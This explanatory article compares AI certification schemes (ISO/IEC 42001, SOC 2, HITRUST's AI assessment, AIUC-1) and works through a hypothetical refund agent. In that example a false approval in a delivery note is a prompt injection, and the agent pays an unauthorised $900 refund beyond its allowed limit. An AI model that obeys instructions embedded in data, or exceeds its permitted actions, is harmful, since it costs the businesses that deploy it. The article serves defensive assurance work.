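# Private certification schemes for AI security and AI agents: HITRUST, AIUC-1 and what they cover

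## What does an AI certificate attest, and what do management-system standards leave out?

An AI certificate is a statement by a body other than the seller that an AI product or the company behind it meets a published set of requirements. Companies that sell AI systems pay for certificates so that customers don't have to rely only on the seller's claims. Some certificates cover the company, which an auditor checks against a management-system standard that sets out how an organisation must govern its work. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. Other certificates cover a specific AI system. The two main product-level schemes are the AI security assessment of HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025.

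Governments and firms call this whole trade AI assurance. It consists of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and telling others the result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK market at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

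### Who vouches for what

Standards bodies first developed the vocabulary of certification for manufactured goods. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explains it using water pipes and coffee pots as examples. The umbrella term, conformity assessment, means showing that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the standard vocabulary, classifies those who do this by their stake in the result. The first party provides the thing being assessed, the second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using it.

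An attestation is a public statement that requirements have been fulfilled, issued after someone reviews the evidence and makes a decision. Tests and audits supply evidence but are not attestations themselves. A test determines a characteristic of the thing by a set method, while an audit is a systematic, documented check of records and other information against the requirements. An attestation is a certification if an independent body issues it, and a supplier's declaration of conformity if the seller does. People often call the seller's declaration "self-certification", but Electropedia's *first-party attestation* marks that term as deprecated because readers confuse it with the work of certification bodies.

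| | Who issues it | What it concerns | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | The seller | The seller's own product or system | Buyers, mostly where a fault would do little harm |
| Test or audit report | A laboratory or auditor, in-house or external | The evidence | Whoever decides on the attestation |
| Certificate | A certification body | A product, a management system or a person | Buyers, regulators, business partners |
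| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The competence of a certifier or laboratory | Anyone who has to decide whether to trust the certifier |

A buyer can learn from a certificate only about the requirements behind it. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not help, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The assurance an attestation provides also carries no contractual or other legal guarantee of its own, as Gaia-X's *Attestation* notes.

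Accreditation causes the most confusion. An "accredited auditor" on an AI certificate may have been checked by a national body or by the company selling the scheme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. It advises customers to check whether a certification body is accredited, though it notes that accreditation is not compulsory. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits at the top of the accreditation system for ISO standards, having taken over from the International Accreditation Forum, which closed on 1 January 2026. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, published by the large certification body DNV, points out that for other standards the scheme owner, the organisation that writes and maintains the rules, often governs accreditation itself. ISO's vocabulary allows for this, since it lists government, scheme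 owners and market acceptance as possible sources of an accreditation body's authority.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001, which it published in December 2023, as the world's first standard for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its business. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt the standard. According to *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026), it has seven mandatory clauses, numbered 4 to 10, and an annex of 38 controls. A company need not apply all 38. Hyperproof, a compliance software vendor, explains that the company uses its risk assessment to write a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it applies, the ones it leaves out and the reasons.

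The clause headings in the standard's text, which ISO (2023) also published, give a fair picture of what the auditor goes through:

- the scope of the system, and the company's role towards the AI in it (developer, provider, user);
- an AI policy from top management, with named responsibilities;
- a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks;
- an impact assessment for the AI systems, on matters such as safety and fairness;
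- monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management;
- corrective action, meaning action that removes the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and keeps it from recurring.

The external audit has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, the auditor first spends a day or two reviewing the design of the management system and its documents. In the second stage, which usually takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes at work and collects evidence that the company follows its own documents. That evidence can include records from the AI itself. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* AS ISO/IEC 42001 lists operational monitoring and event logs among the documents a company should expect to keep, along with its policy, assessments and internal audit reports.

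In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The final draft bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on AI management and from doing those clients' internal audits, even under another name (ISO, 2025). It also requires audit teams to know AI principles, tools and techniques as well as management standards.

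### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2, and only a firm of certified public accountants can sign the report. As arc42's *SOC 2* correctly states, the examination produces a report that the company shares with customers and prospects, not a certificate. Sellers nevertheless often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified".

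AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) divides the report into three parts. The company describes its system. Its management asserts in writing that the description is right and that the controls in it were suitable and worked. The auditor then gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the tests of controls and their results. This is the fuller "type 2" report, which covers a period of time; a "type 1" report covers a single date. In both, the auditor offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, and measures the controls against commitments the company has made to its customers. The AICPA restricts the report to readers who know enough about the system to interpret it.

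SOC 2 audits use AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), whose title lists the five categories. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, from the audit firm Linford & Company, explains that only security is mandatory and that the audited company chooses whether to include the others. The firm also recalls a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2" and passed it off as real. AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* services page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor in this market. It is therefore worth checking who signed a report before reading its contents.

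### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, proposes defining an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and, with some autonomy, selects, orders and carries out actions, for instance through tools. For example, a software company might sell online shops a customer-service agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 without approval if the goods have been returned, but a member of staff must approve anything larger. The software company has put that rule only in the written instructions that the AI model receives at the start of each conversation.

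On a normal day, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and that she has returned it. The model cannot access the shop's database directly, so it makes a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. Here it requests an order lookup using her order number. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the order record to the model as text. The record shows that the kettle is back in the warehouse, so the model makes a second tool call, to the payment function, to refund $60. These requests and replies travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data.

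Another customer orders a $900 camera and writes in the delivery notes that a supervisor has approved a full refund and that no return is necessary. After the camera arrives, he asks the agent for his money back. The agent looks up the order, and the model treats the delivery note in the record as an instruction. It calls the payment function for $900, and the refund goes through because the function has no limit of its own.

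This is a prompt injection, which is text in an AI system's input that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. The agent used its own valid credentials on a function it had permission to call, and the customer never broke into a computer, so the case doesn't fit the idea of security as keeping strangers out. An agent can also produce the same result without an attacker, by misreading the refund rule or picking the wrong payment tool. Failures that arise because the system acts are called agentic failure modes.

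### How a conforming company can still pay the refund

The software company could have held a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the day it lost the money. Suppose its management has adopted an AI policy and made the head of support products responsible for the agent. The risk assessment lists "incorrect refunds" as a moderate risk. To treat this risk, the company writes the refund rule into the agent's instructions and reviews refund totals each month. The impact assessment addresses a reasonable concern, that the agent might turn away honest customers. Before release, staff tested the agent on several hundred typical customer questions, and it answered them well. Internal auditors have confirmed that the monthly reviews take place. The external auditor reads the documentation, interviews the head of support products, sits in on a review and finds the processes in order.

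Nobody in that chain typed a false approval into an order note to see what the agent would do. The standard allows such a test. It calls for monitoring and measurement, but IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* observes that the company can decide what to monitor and measure. A more careful company would have listed prompt injection as a risk and paid specialists to attack the agent. The auditor would then have checked that the tests took place and that someone acted on the findings. Both companies can earn the same certificate, so a shop cannot tell from the certificate alone which of the two it is buying from.

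Given the AI knowledge that ISO asks of audit teams, a good auditor may well question why a payment-making agent's risk assessment never mentions prompt injection. This safeguard depends on the individual auditor, however, and it would lead to a better risk assessment before it led to any evidence of what the agent does under attack.

A SOC 2 report on the same company would probably have missed the problem too. Under the security criteria, the auditor would check matters such as who can log in to the payment system, and the agent was allowed to. The closest category is processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. If the company had included that optional category, the auditor might have compared a sample of refunds with the shop's rule and found the $900 refund, but only after the money was gone. If no such refund had yet occurred, the sample would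 have shown no sign of the problem, even though the agent was just as easy to fool.

Neither document is at fault for this omission, because neither was written to assess individual AI agents. ISO says 42001 offers a way of managing AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The AICPA's criteria date from 2017, years before anyone sold agents of this kind. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, written from the buyer's side, likewise concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour, and that agent-specific risks fall outside SOC 2's scope. AIUC makes the point most forcefully, arguing that certificates about a provider do not by themselves show that a particular deployment is properly configured and controlled. AIUC sells the alternative, an interest it disclosed to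 the Financial Stability Board, but its argument here goes little further than ISO's own description of 42001.

### What the management system contributes

The management system becomes useful the next morning, when somebody at the shop notices the $900 and complains. In a company that actually follows ISO/IEC 42001, the head of support products is responsible for the complaint and cannot simply pass it to the model's supplier. Getting the money back would settle this one case, but the standard requires corrective action to remove the cause. The company would therefore have to work out that order notes reach the model as if they were trustworthy and that the $100 limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. It would then build the limit into the payment function for every shop that uses the agent, and check afterwards that the change works.

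The requirement that each organisation define its role also helps. The software company may have assumed that each shop caps refunds in its own payment system, while the shops assumed that the agent came with a cap. If both have written down who is responsible for what, they are more likely to discover the gap before a customer does. The standard also has a clause on planning changes, which matters when the company switches to a newer model that reads order notes differently. A test of last spring's version doesn't cover that change, and a test finding does little for the shop if it reaches nobody with the authority to fix the agent.

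For these reasons, few people in the field treat the two kinds of certificate as rivals. Zeltser advises buyers who see an AIUC-1 certificate to ask whether the vendor also holds ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO's draft rules for certifiers, a product scheme may incorporate a 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate testing. BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 vs. HITRUST's AI Frameworks* (2025) describes 42001 as broader, covering many risks besides cybersecurity, and HITRUST's 44 AI security controls as more prescriptive.

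None of this would have stopped the first $900. To prevent it, someone had to set a limit the model could not bypass, or test the agent with attacks before a customer tried one. Can a scheme that assesses the product itself detect or prevent such a failure?

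## What does HITRUST's AI security assessment check?

HITRUST's assessment examines a particular AI system, so it can at least be applied to the refund agent. It checks whether the company running the system has protected it against a list of known security threats. HITRUST launched the assessment on 19 November 2024 for AI platforms and AI systems already in use (HITRUST, 2024).

HITRUST is best known for the HITRUST CSF, a large catalogue of security and privacy requirements. The catalogue's structure is based on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, the international standards for information security, and it incorporates more than 60 other regulations, standards and frameworks. HITRUST added the AI requirements in version 11.4.0. Outside firms accredited by HITRUST test a company against the requirements, and HITRUST then decides whether to issue the certificate.

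### An addition to an ordinary security certificate

To get the AI certificate, a company must add the AI requirements to one of HITRUST's three general security assessments, which are e1 (the lightest), i1 and r2 (the most demanding). The addition is called ai1 or ai2, depending on which assessment it is added to.

| Base assessment | Requirements in the base | AI addition | What the assessor must score | Pass mark for the AI requirements | Validity |
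|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 44 | ai1 | Implementation | 83 | One year |
| i1 | 182 | ai1 | Implementation | 83 | One year |
| r2 | Tailored to the organisation | ai2 | Policy, procedure and implementation | 62 | Two years, with an interim assessment |

The e1 has 44 requirements of its own, the same as the maximum number of AI requirements, so the two sets are easy to confuse.

HITRUST's reason for the pairing is that AI systems are still IT systems. In the refund case, a thief with a stolen password for the payment system doesn't need to fool a model. A company that fails the base assessment therefore gets no AI certificate, however well it did on the AI requirements. HITRUST instead gives it a "validated only" report, which sets out the results without certifying them.

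The AI certificate lasts as long as the base certificate, so it runs for one or two years. Holders of an r2 must pass an interim assessment by the first anniversary, and for ai2 that assessment includes a sample of the AI requirements and any corrective action plans still open. HITRUST can revoke the AI certificate at that point and leave the r2 in place.

HITRUST (2024) "strongly recommends" the AI addition to companies whose certified platforms use AI but does not require it. A software company can therefore hold a valid r2 for a platform containing a refund agent that nobody has assessed against the AI requirements. Buyers can check for the AI addition by looking for the letters "ai" on the certificate.

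### Who can apply

Only providers of AI systems are eligible, meaning companies that offer an AI application or a platform for building one. The software company that sells the refund agent qualifies even though it rents its model, but the shops that use the agent do not. HITRUST certifies only systems in operation, so a team whose AI software has not yet been installed anywhere is also ineligible.

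HITRUST gives the example of a job board whose staff paste every CV into a commercial chatbot, along with standard questions, to decide which candidates go forward. The board relies heavily on AI, but its own software never connects to the model, so this is an AI-enabled process rather than an AI system that can be certified. If the board's software called the same model automatically, the company could apply for certification.

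HITRUST accepts generative models, predictive models (which classify or forecast from data) and older expert systems made of if-then rules for assessment. It refuses any system that AI regulation bans in the applicant's jurisdiction.

### From 27 requirements to 44

A company's answers to three questions determine how many of the 44 AI requirements it faces. The main question is what type of model the system uses. Every system gets 27 base requirements, and the total rises to 36 for a predictive model or 41 for a generative one. The second question is whether confidential data was used to train or tune the model, or reaches its prompts through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. If so, a generative system faces all 44. The third is whether the model's design is a company secret, which adds at most two requirements, on encryption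 and on how much information leaks out.

The refund agent uses a supplier's proprietary generative model, so it starts at 41 requirements. Its lookup tool passes order records containing names and addresses to the model. Whether that counts as RAG is debatable, but a company that decides it does must also review the data it feeds to the model and remove fields the model doesn't need. HITRUST intends this to prevent leaks, but an engineer doing the review might well ask why the model needs to see delivery notes, and dropping them would have stopped the $900 refund.

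### Thirteen threats

HITRUST derived the requirements from a list of 13 threats, which it compiled from 22 publications by security bodies, governments and companies. Its *Appendix AI security threats* sorts the threats into five groups.

| Group | Threats | Which apply to generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attacks | Denial of AI service (overloading the system) | Yes |
| Input-based attacks | Prompt injection; evasion (inputs that make a model misclassify); model inversion (reconstructing training data); model extraction and theft | Prompt injection only |
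| Poisoning attacks | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Both |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromised third-party training datasets; compromised third-party models or code | Both |
| Threats inherent to language models | Confabulation (confident false statements); disclosure of sensitive information; excessive agency; harmful code generation | All four |

Ten of the 13 apply to the refund agent. The $900 refund involved both the prompt injection in the delivery note and excessive agency, which HITRUST defines as a generative system taking "actions outside of the developer intent, organizational policy" or legal and contractual requirements. HITRUST attributes excessive agency to too many permissions or functions, too much autonomy, vaguely defined limits or a lack of human oversight. The definition does not require an attacker, so it also covers an agent that misreads the refund rule.

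HITRUST cites advice on excessive agency from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software security risks, as a source for three requirements:

- least privilege for generative models;
- the ability of humans to intervene;
- limits on how often a user can call the model.

### The requirements that matter most for an agent

HITRUST makes prompt injection much harder to overlook than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The company must identify the relevant AI threats before it deploys a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever a security incident occurs. Prompt injection is one of the examples in the requirement's text. The company must then carry out threat modelling, comparing each threat with its existing defences and deciding whether to add more. If the file for an agent that makes payments doesn't mention prompt injection, the assessor has clear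 grounds to object.

**Security evaluation.** The company must test the system's security with AI-specific threats in mind, for example by red-teaming or penetration testing. It must do so before deploying a new model, before a major infrastructure change and at least once a year, and it must act on the results. This improves on a standard that only permits such tests. But the company arranges the tests itself, and the assessor's suggested procedure is to read a sample of the reports and check their timing and follow-up. HITRUST sets no minimum number of attacks and no maximum success rate. The requirement's examples of threats are poisoning and model inversion, and according to HITRUST's register, model inversion does not apply to generative models. A lenient assessor could therefore accept a report from testers who never tried an attack such as putting a false approval in an order note.

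**Least privilege** is the principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs. HITRUST applies it to the data a generative model can reach and to the actions it can take, including through tools. The refund agent should therefore be unable to browse the whole customer database or pay a supplier's invoice. It is less clear whether the principle also limits the size of a refund. An assessor might accept that the agent needs the refund function, while a stricter one would say that it needs only to pay up to $100 on its own, so the function should reject anything more. The stricter reading fits the principle better and would have prevented the loss, but HITRUST's text does not mention limits on amounts, and its one example of a capability to restrict is messaging.

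**Human intervention.** The application's design must let staff evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them and intervene in actions the model starts, such as sending emails or changing records. The shop's agent pays refunds at once, so staff have no chance to stop a $900 refund. An assessor who asked for a demonstration would probably discover this. However, the requirement is that staff can intervene, not that anyone must approve large payments in advance, so the company might argue that an off switch for the agent is enough.

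**Rate limits** on calls to the model hinder an attacker who needs many attempts to find a wording that works, but they don't stop one whose first delivery note succeeds.

**Change control.** The company must document, test and approve changes to the model and its tools before they go live. It must also read the release notes when it moves to a newer version of a supplier's model. HITRUST refers to the tools as "language model tools such as agents and plugins", which treats an agent as something attached to a model. For the refund agent, the requirement would cover a new tool for cancelling orders or a change to the payment function. Under other requirements, the company must document and back up the written instructions that contain the $100 rule, and check them at least monthly for suspicious changes.

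**Input filtering.** The system must screen user inputs for malicious content before the model processes them, whatever their form or source. A company that screens only the chat window would miss the delivery note, which sits in an order record. It might still claim to comply, but the requirement's phrase "regardless of modality or source" is evidence against that claim. So is one of HITRUST's sources for the requirement, advice from the data company Snowflake on indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through material the model retrieves. Even a filter that checks order records could miss the attack, because "a supervisor has approved this refund" is an ordinary thing to write on an order. The suggested test is to review the system's configuration and confirm that filtering takes place, which reveals little about how many attacks get through.

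HITRUST's output controls include a requirement to keep sensitive data, such as private phone numbers, out of what users see, and another to neutralise code in the model's text before other software processes it. Neither would detect an unauthorised refund issued by an AI agent.

**Logging and monitoring.** The company must keep an exact log of every model input and output, along with the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model's version. Staff could use these records to trace the $900 back to the delivery note. The company must also check the inputs and outputs for signs of attack at least once a month. If it checks only monthly, a customer who had found the trick could use it for several weeks between checks.

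Together, the requirements would very probably get the software company to consider prompt injection. Whether they would lead to a payment limit depends on how strictly the assessor reads three or four of them, and then on the scoring.

### How a company passes

The company selects the AI option in MyCSF, HITRUST's online assessment tool, and marks the platforms that use AI. An external assessor then tests the company against each requirement that applies.

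HITRUST scores controls at up to five levels of maturity. For a control on changes to tools, an assessor would look for a rule that changes must be tested (policy), instructions for staff on how to test them (procedure) and a sample of actual changes with test results and approvals (implemented). The last two levels cover whether the company tracks how well the control works (measured) and whether it deals with the problems it finds (managed). An ai1 assessment scores only the implemented level. An ai2 assessment scores the first three, and the company may choose to include the last two. Because ai2 scores more levels, its lower pass mark of 62 does not make it the easier test.

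Both pass marks are averages across all the AI requirements that apply. In ai2, the AI requirements also count towards the average for each security domain of the r2, and every domain must reach 62. In ai1, they don't count towards the domain scores of the base assessment, so the average of 83 is the only numerical threshold.

Because the score is an average, a company can fail some requirements and still pass, and HITRUST states that a company need not fully implement every requirement. Suppose the software company faces 41 requirements in an ai1 assessment, each scored from 0 to 100. If it scored zero on six and 100 on the other 35, its average would be just over 85. The six could include least privilege, human intervention, input filtering and security evaluation, the four that matter most for the refund. Such a lopsided result is unlikely, and low scores can lead to a recorded gap or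 a corrective action plan. But scoring zero on one requirement lowers the average by only about 2.4 points, so an agent with no means of holding back a large payment could easily pass. A buyer should ask for the full certification report, not just the letter that accompanies it.

After the assessor submits the work, HITRUST reviews a sample of the AI requirements before it issues anything. This review is valuable because assessors are still learning about AI security. In 2024, a HITRUST working group of assessors advised that a team should combine knowledge of AI and of security, but it recommended no particular AI qualification because the field was too new. Teams that had never assessed an AI system could consider putting a letter on file explaining how they had made up for their inexperience, for instance by training. Frazier & Deeter's *HITRUST Assessment Handbook v1.2*, a summary by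 an assessor firm, describes the updated rules for 2026 as tightening controls and making assessors and their clients more accountable.

### Borrowing results from a supplier

The software company cannot inspect how its model supplier trained the model or who can access the model's files. HITRUST deals with this through inheritance, which lets a company reuse results from its supplier's HITRUST assessment. HITRUST counts 25 of the 44 AI requirements as at least partly inheritable. Inheritance works only if the supplier takes part in the inheritance programme and has had the same AI requirements assessed.

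A company can inherit results on restricting access to the model, and it can share responsibility for logging and input filtering with the supplier. It cannot inherit results on least privilege, human intervention, control over changes to tools, or security evaluation. This division is sensible because those four depend on what the company has built around the model. For example, a supplier's certificate is no evidence that a shop's payment function has a limit.

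If the supplier has no results to offer, a company seeking ai1 may "carve out" the requirements that the supplier performs, leaving them outside its own assessment. The e1 and i1 also allow this, but HITRUST prohibits it in an r2 and therefore in ai2. Someone relying on an ai1 certificate should check whether the model supplier's part was carved out.

### What the certificate does not cover

HITRUST's *Not inclusive of risks introduced by simply using AI* sets out the assessment's limits. The certificate covers security, which HITRUST treats as one AI risk among several, alongside ethics, privacy and safety. If the refund agent turned away honest customers because they wrote poor English, that would be a fairness problem, which the assessment doesn't cover, although an ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment should consider it. HITRUST says the certificate complements ISO/IEC 42001 and compliance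 with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but doesn't replace either. It adds that the assessment's requirements are not exhaustive.

HITRUST also offers a separate, broader assessment with a similar name, the AI Risk Management Assessment. It has 51 controls and is open to any organisation, including those with no HITRUST certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it gives an organisation a roadmap for closing gaps in how it manages AI risk, but does not lead to a certificate. A vendor that has "completed a HITRUST AI assessment" may have done only this one, so buyers may want to ask which assessment it was.

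### Revisions since the launch

In 2024, HITRUST planned to add requirements for organisations whose staff merely use AI, such as training and acceptable-use policies. These were due in version 12 of the CSF in the second half of 2025 and would be available for every HITRUST assessment. The schedule appears to have slipped. HITRUST released version 11.8.0, a point release, on 7 May 2026, according to Linford & Company's *HITRUST 2026 Trust Report*. New e1 and i1 assessments have had to use it since then.

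The 2026 revisions also seem to have changed little for agents. Del Giudice, Hamilton and Fonseca (2026), in *HITRUST® January Quarterly 2026 Newsletter*, report that version 11.7 changed the basic e1 and i1 requirements. HITRUST's list of changes includes replacing a rule on limiting outsiders' access with one on checking that suppliers meet their security contracts. Bright Defense's *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings* describes the May release as adding and updating mappings and reducing overlap between requirements. A mapping records which HITRUST requirement corresponds to which outside rule, so it does not in itself give an assessor anything new to test. These revisions therefore probably did not give agents requirements of their own.

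HITRUST has reacted faster to attackers who use AI. After the AI company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, HITRUST proposed tightening some ordinary security requirements because such models shorten the time between when a software flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. HITRUST's *Request for comment AI-enabled vulnerability identification changes* lists five affected requirements for the e1 and fifteen for the i1 and r2. The changes would help the software company patch its servers sooner, but they don't address attacks that use a delivery note to trick a refund agent. HITRUST's own threat analysis for the first quarter of 2026, as reported in TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 report highlights surge in AI-enabled cyber attacks*, found that attackers were increasingly exploiting AI agents' tools to carry out unauthorised actions and extract sensitive data.

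## What does an AI agent have to do to earn AIUC-1?

To earn an AIUC-1 certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor the policies and technical limits around its agent, then let AIUC attack the agent to test whether they work. One of those limits is a cap on the transactions an agent can make on its own, which does not appear in HITRUST's text. An AIUC-1 auditor would therefore have to ask about the refund agent's missing payment limit, however strictly that auditor interprets a principle such as least privilege.

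### The launch in July 2025

AIUC introduced itself and its standard on 23 July 2025, with $15 million in seed funding. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the three founders. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire. Brandon Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

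They said large companies hesitated to buy agents. Nat Friedman, who led the funding round, had seen this as head of GitHub, where customers were wary of the coding assistant Copilot, partly because of intellectual property risks. Konrad (2025) sums up Kvist's mission as two questions: what would make you trust an AI agent more, and who pays when something goes wrong? AIUC-1 addresses the first, and insurance tied to the certificate addresses the second. Kvist likened the standard to SOC 2, which helped young software companies reassure big customers, and to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of the carmakers. Konrad found that other founders' first reactions were mixed.

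The first version of AIUC-1 drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. AIUC added auditable safeguards for agents. John Bautista, a partner at the law firm Orrick, helped create the standard.

Later accounts report many more contributors. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC authorised, credited a consortium of over 60 security leaders at large companies. The accounting firm Sensiba puts the consortium at more than 250 and says AIUC developed the standard with MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford AI lab. Both firms sell AIUC-1 audits, and a head count doesn't show how much any contributor wrote. At least one contributor, the voice AI company ElevenLabs, is also a customer. Limebear's article on the company's website, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*,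 says ElevenLabs helped shape the voice requirements and holds a certificate.

### Requirements and controls

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 contains 51 active requirements in six domains. It also lists two retired requirements, which AIUC merged into others earlier that year. AIUC attached the full text to its response to the Financial Stability Board.

| Domain | Active requirements | Example | What the company has to show |
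|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | A003, limit the agent's access to data | Settings that confine the agent to data its task needs |
| B. Security | 10 | B006, prevent unauthorised agent actions | Restrictions to approved services, and alerts when the agent tries to go beyond them |
| C. Safety | 12 | C002, test before deployment | Test results, an assessment of the problems found and a sign-off by the person responsible |
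| D. Reliability | 4 | D003, restrict unsafe tool calls | Checks on each call, limits on transactions and a record of calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | E004, assign accountability | A list of changes that need approval, and a named approver for each |
| F. Society | 2 | F002, prevent catastrophic misuse | The model developer's test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |

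Each AIUC-1 requirement states an outcome, and the controls beneath it are the measures that produce it. To be certified, a company needs the core controls ("shoulds") for every requirement that applies to its agent, while the supplemental controls ("mays") are optional. Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Counting the lines in AIUC's text gives a higher number because some controls are split into several statements.

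Most controls come with examples instead of a prescribed method. To detect hostile inputs, for instance, a company might watch for known patterns of prompt injection or for users who exceed their rate limits. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different defences under the same control.

An agent's capabilities determine which requirements it faces. Voice agents get voice-specific tests, and a refund agent that writes no software can presumably skip B010, on secure patterns in generated code. Five requirements are optional:

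- C007, flagging high-risk outputs for human review;
- C008, monitoring the AI system across risk categories;
- C009, letting users give feedback and intervene in real time;
- E013, a quality management system;
- E017, documents that explain how the system works.

The first three are odd things to leave optional for an agent that moves money, and HITRUST makes human intervention mandatory. AIUC-1 requires plans for handling failures, but it mentions the ability to freeze the system only as an example of what a plan might contain. E017 also matters to the shops, because under one of its supplemental controls the software company writes down which security duties are its own and which belong to whoever deploys the agent. That document would have settled who was responsible for capping refunds.

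### Requirements that documents can meet

Many of the requirements, particularly under accountability, call for paperwork that a management-system auditor would recognise. E004 requires the company to list the changes that need formal approval, such as switching to another model, materially changing the model's standing instructions, adding or removing a guardrail, and changing the user's workflow. It also suggests treating any change that moves performance on the company's evaluations by 10% as material. The auditor then looks for a responsible person and a record of that person's approvals. At the software company, rewording the sentence that contains the $100 rule would need a recorded approval.

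E001 to E003 require plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). The hallucination plan covers cases that cost customers substantial money. It must specify who takes immediate steps to limit the damage and how the company will inform customers. A written plan with named staff meets this requirement, and the core controls don't require a rehearsal.

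C001 requires a risk taxonomy, which lists the ways the agent could do harm and gives each a severity. AIUC's testers use this taxonomy, so it has more influence than most documents. If the company lists "refund without approval" as a severe risk, for example, C012 requires it to have outsiders test for that risk at least every three months. A short list reduces what the C012 tests cover, although the separate requirement to test tool calls still applies.

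Some requirements have titles that suggest a technical safeguard, but a company can meet them with documents. A004 is called "Protect IP & trade secrets", but its one core control is guidance telling users what confidential information to keep out of the system. Software that detects proprietary information in the agent's answers is supplemental. For A007, on copyright and trademark violations, the company documents the protections its model supplier offers, such as a promise to cover legal claims. The core controls for both society requirements are the model developer's own test results, so the software company can meet them with documents it didn't write. That seems reasonable for a refund agent, since any knowledge of nerve gas would come from the supplier's model. But a buyer worried about leaked trade secrets should read the controls under A004 and not just its title.

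### Requirements that need a working safeguard

For other requirements, the auditor has to examine the system itself. Sensiba says an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. Under A003, the software company would show the settings that let the agent open only the order under discussion. AIUC treats some more advanced measures as supplemental, such as a verifiable identity for every agent or permissions that last for only one subtask.

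A005 covers keeping each customer's data separate from other customers' data. The refund agent serves many shops from one platform, so the auditor would look for the controls that keep a shoe shop's orders out of a camera shop's conversations. A006 calls for safeguards against leaks of personal data in answers and logs, such as software that removes phone numbers before the system stores a conversation.

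B006 requires the company to limit which services an agent can reach. The company might approve two MCP servers, one for orders and one for refunds, and set its network to block everything else. It must also monitor the agent's actions and raise an alert when one crosses a security boundary. Two other measures are supplemental. The company can check whether someone has altered a tool's description since the company approved it, and it can run the agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes can't spread.

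A company also needs working safeguards to meet the safety requirements. Under C004, it must have software that detects and blocks requests outside the agent's purpose, and it must record these attempts and use the record to adjust the boundaries. If a customer asks the refund agent for medical advice, the agent should redirect them, and the auditor can check the filter and the log. Under D001, developers must build in ways to limit hallucination, such as having the agent cite the returns policy it relies on or flag answers it is unsure of.

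### Requirements that need an outside tester

Under six of the requirements, the company must have a third party test its agent at least every three months. B001 covers hostile inputs such as prompt injection, D002 covers hallucinations, and D004 covers tool calls. C010 covers harmful outputs, C011 covers out-of-scope outputs, and C012 covers the risks in the company's own taxonomy. The wording would allow any qualified third party to do the testing, but AIUC currently runs the technical evaluations itself.

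Under AIUC-1, someone from outside the company runs these six tests, attacking the agent before it can be certified. ISO/IEC 42001 makes such tests optional, and HITRUST's assessment lets the company arrange its own. For AIUC-1, the company also does its own testing, under C002.

The outside tests also produce records for the auditor. Under the core controls for C010 to C012, D002 and D004, these records must cover the assessor's qualifications and independence, the scope and results of the tests, the fixes and how long each fix took. B001 also requires an owner and a deadline for each finding, depending on its severity.

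### From scoping to certificate

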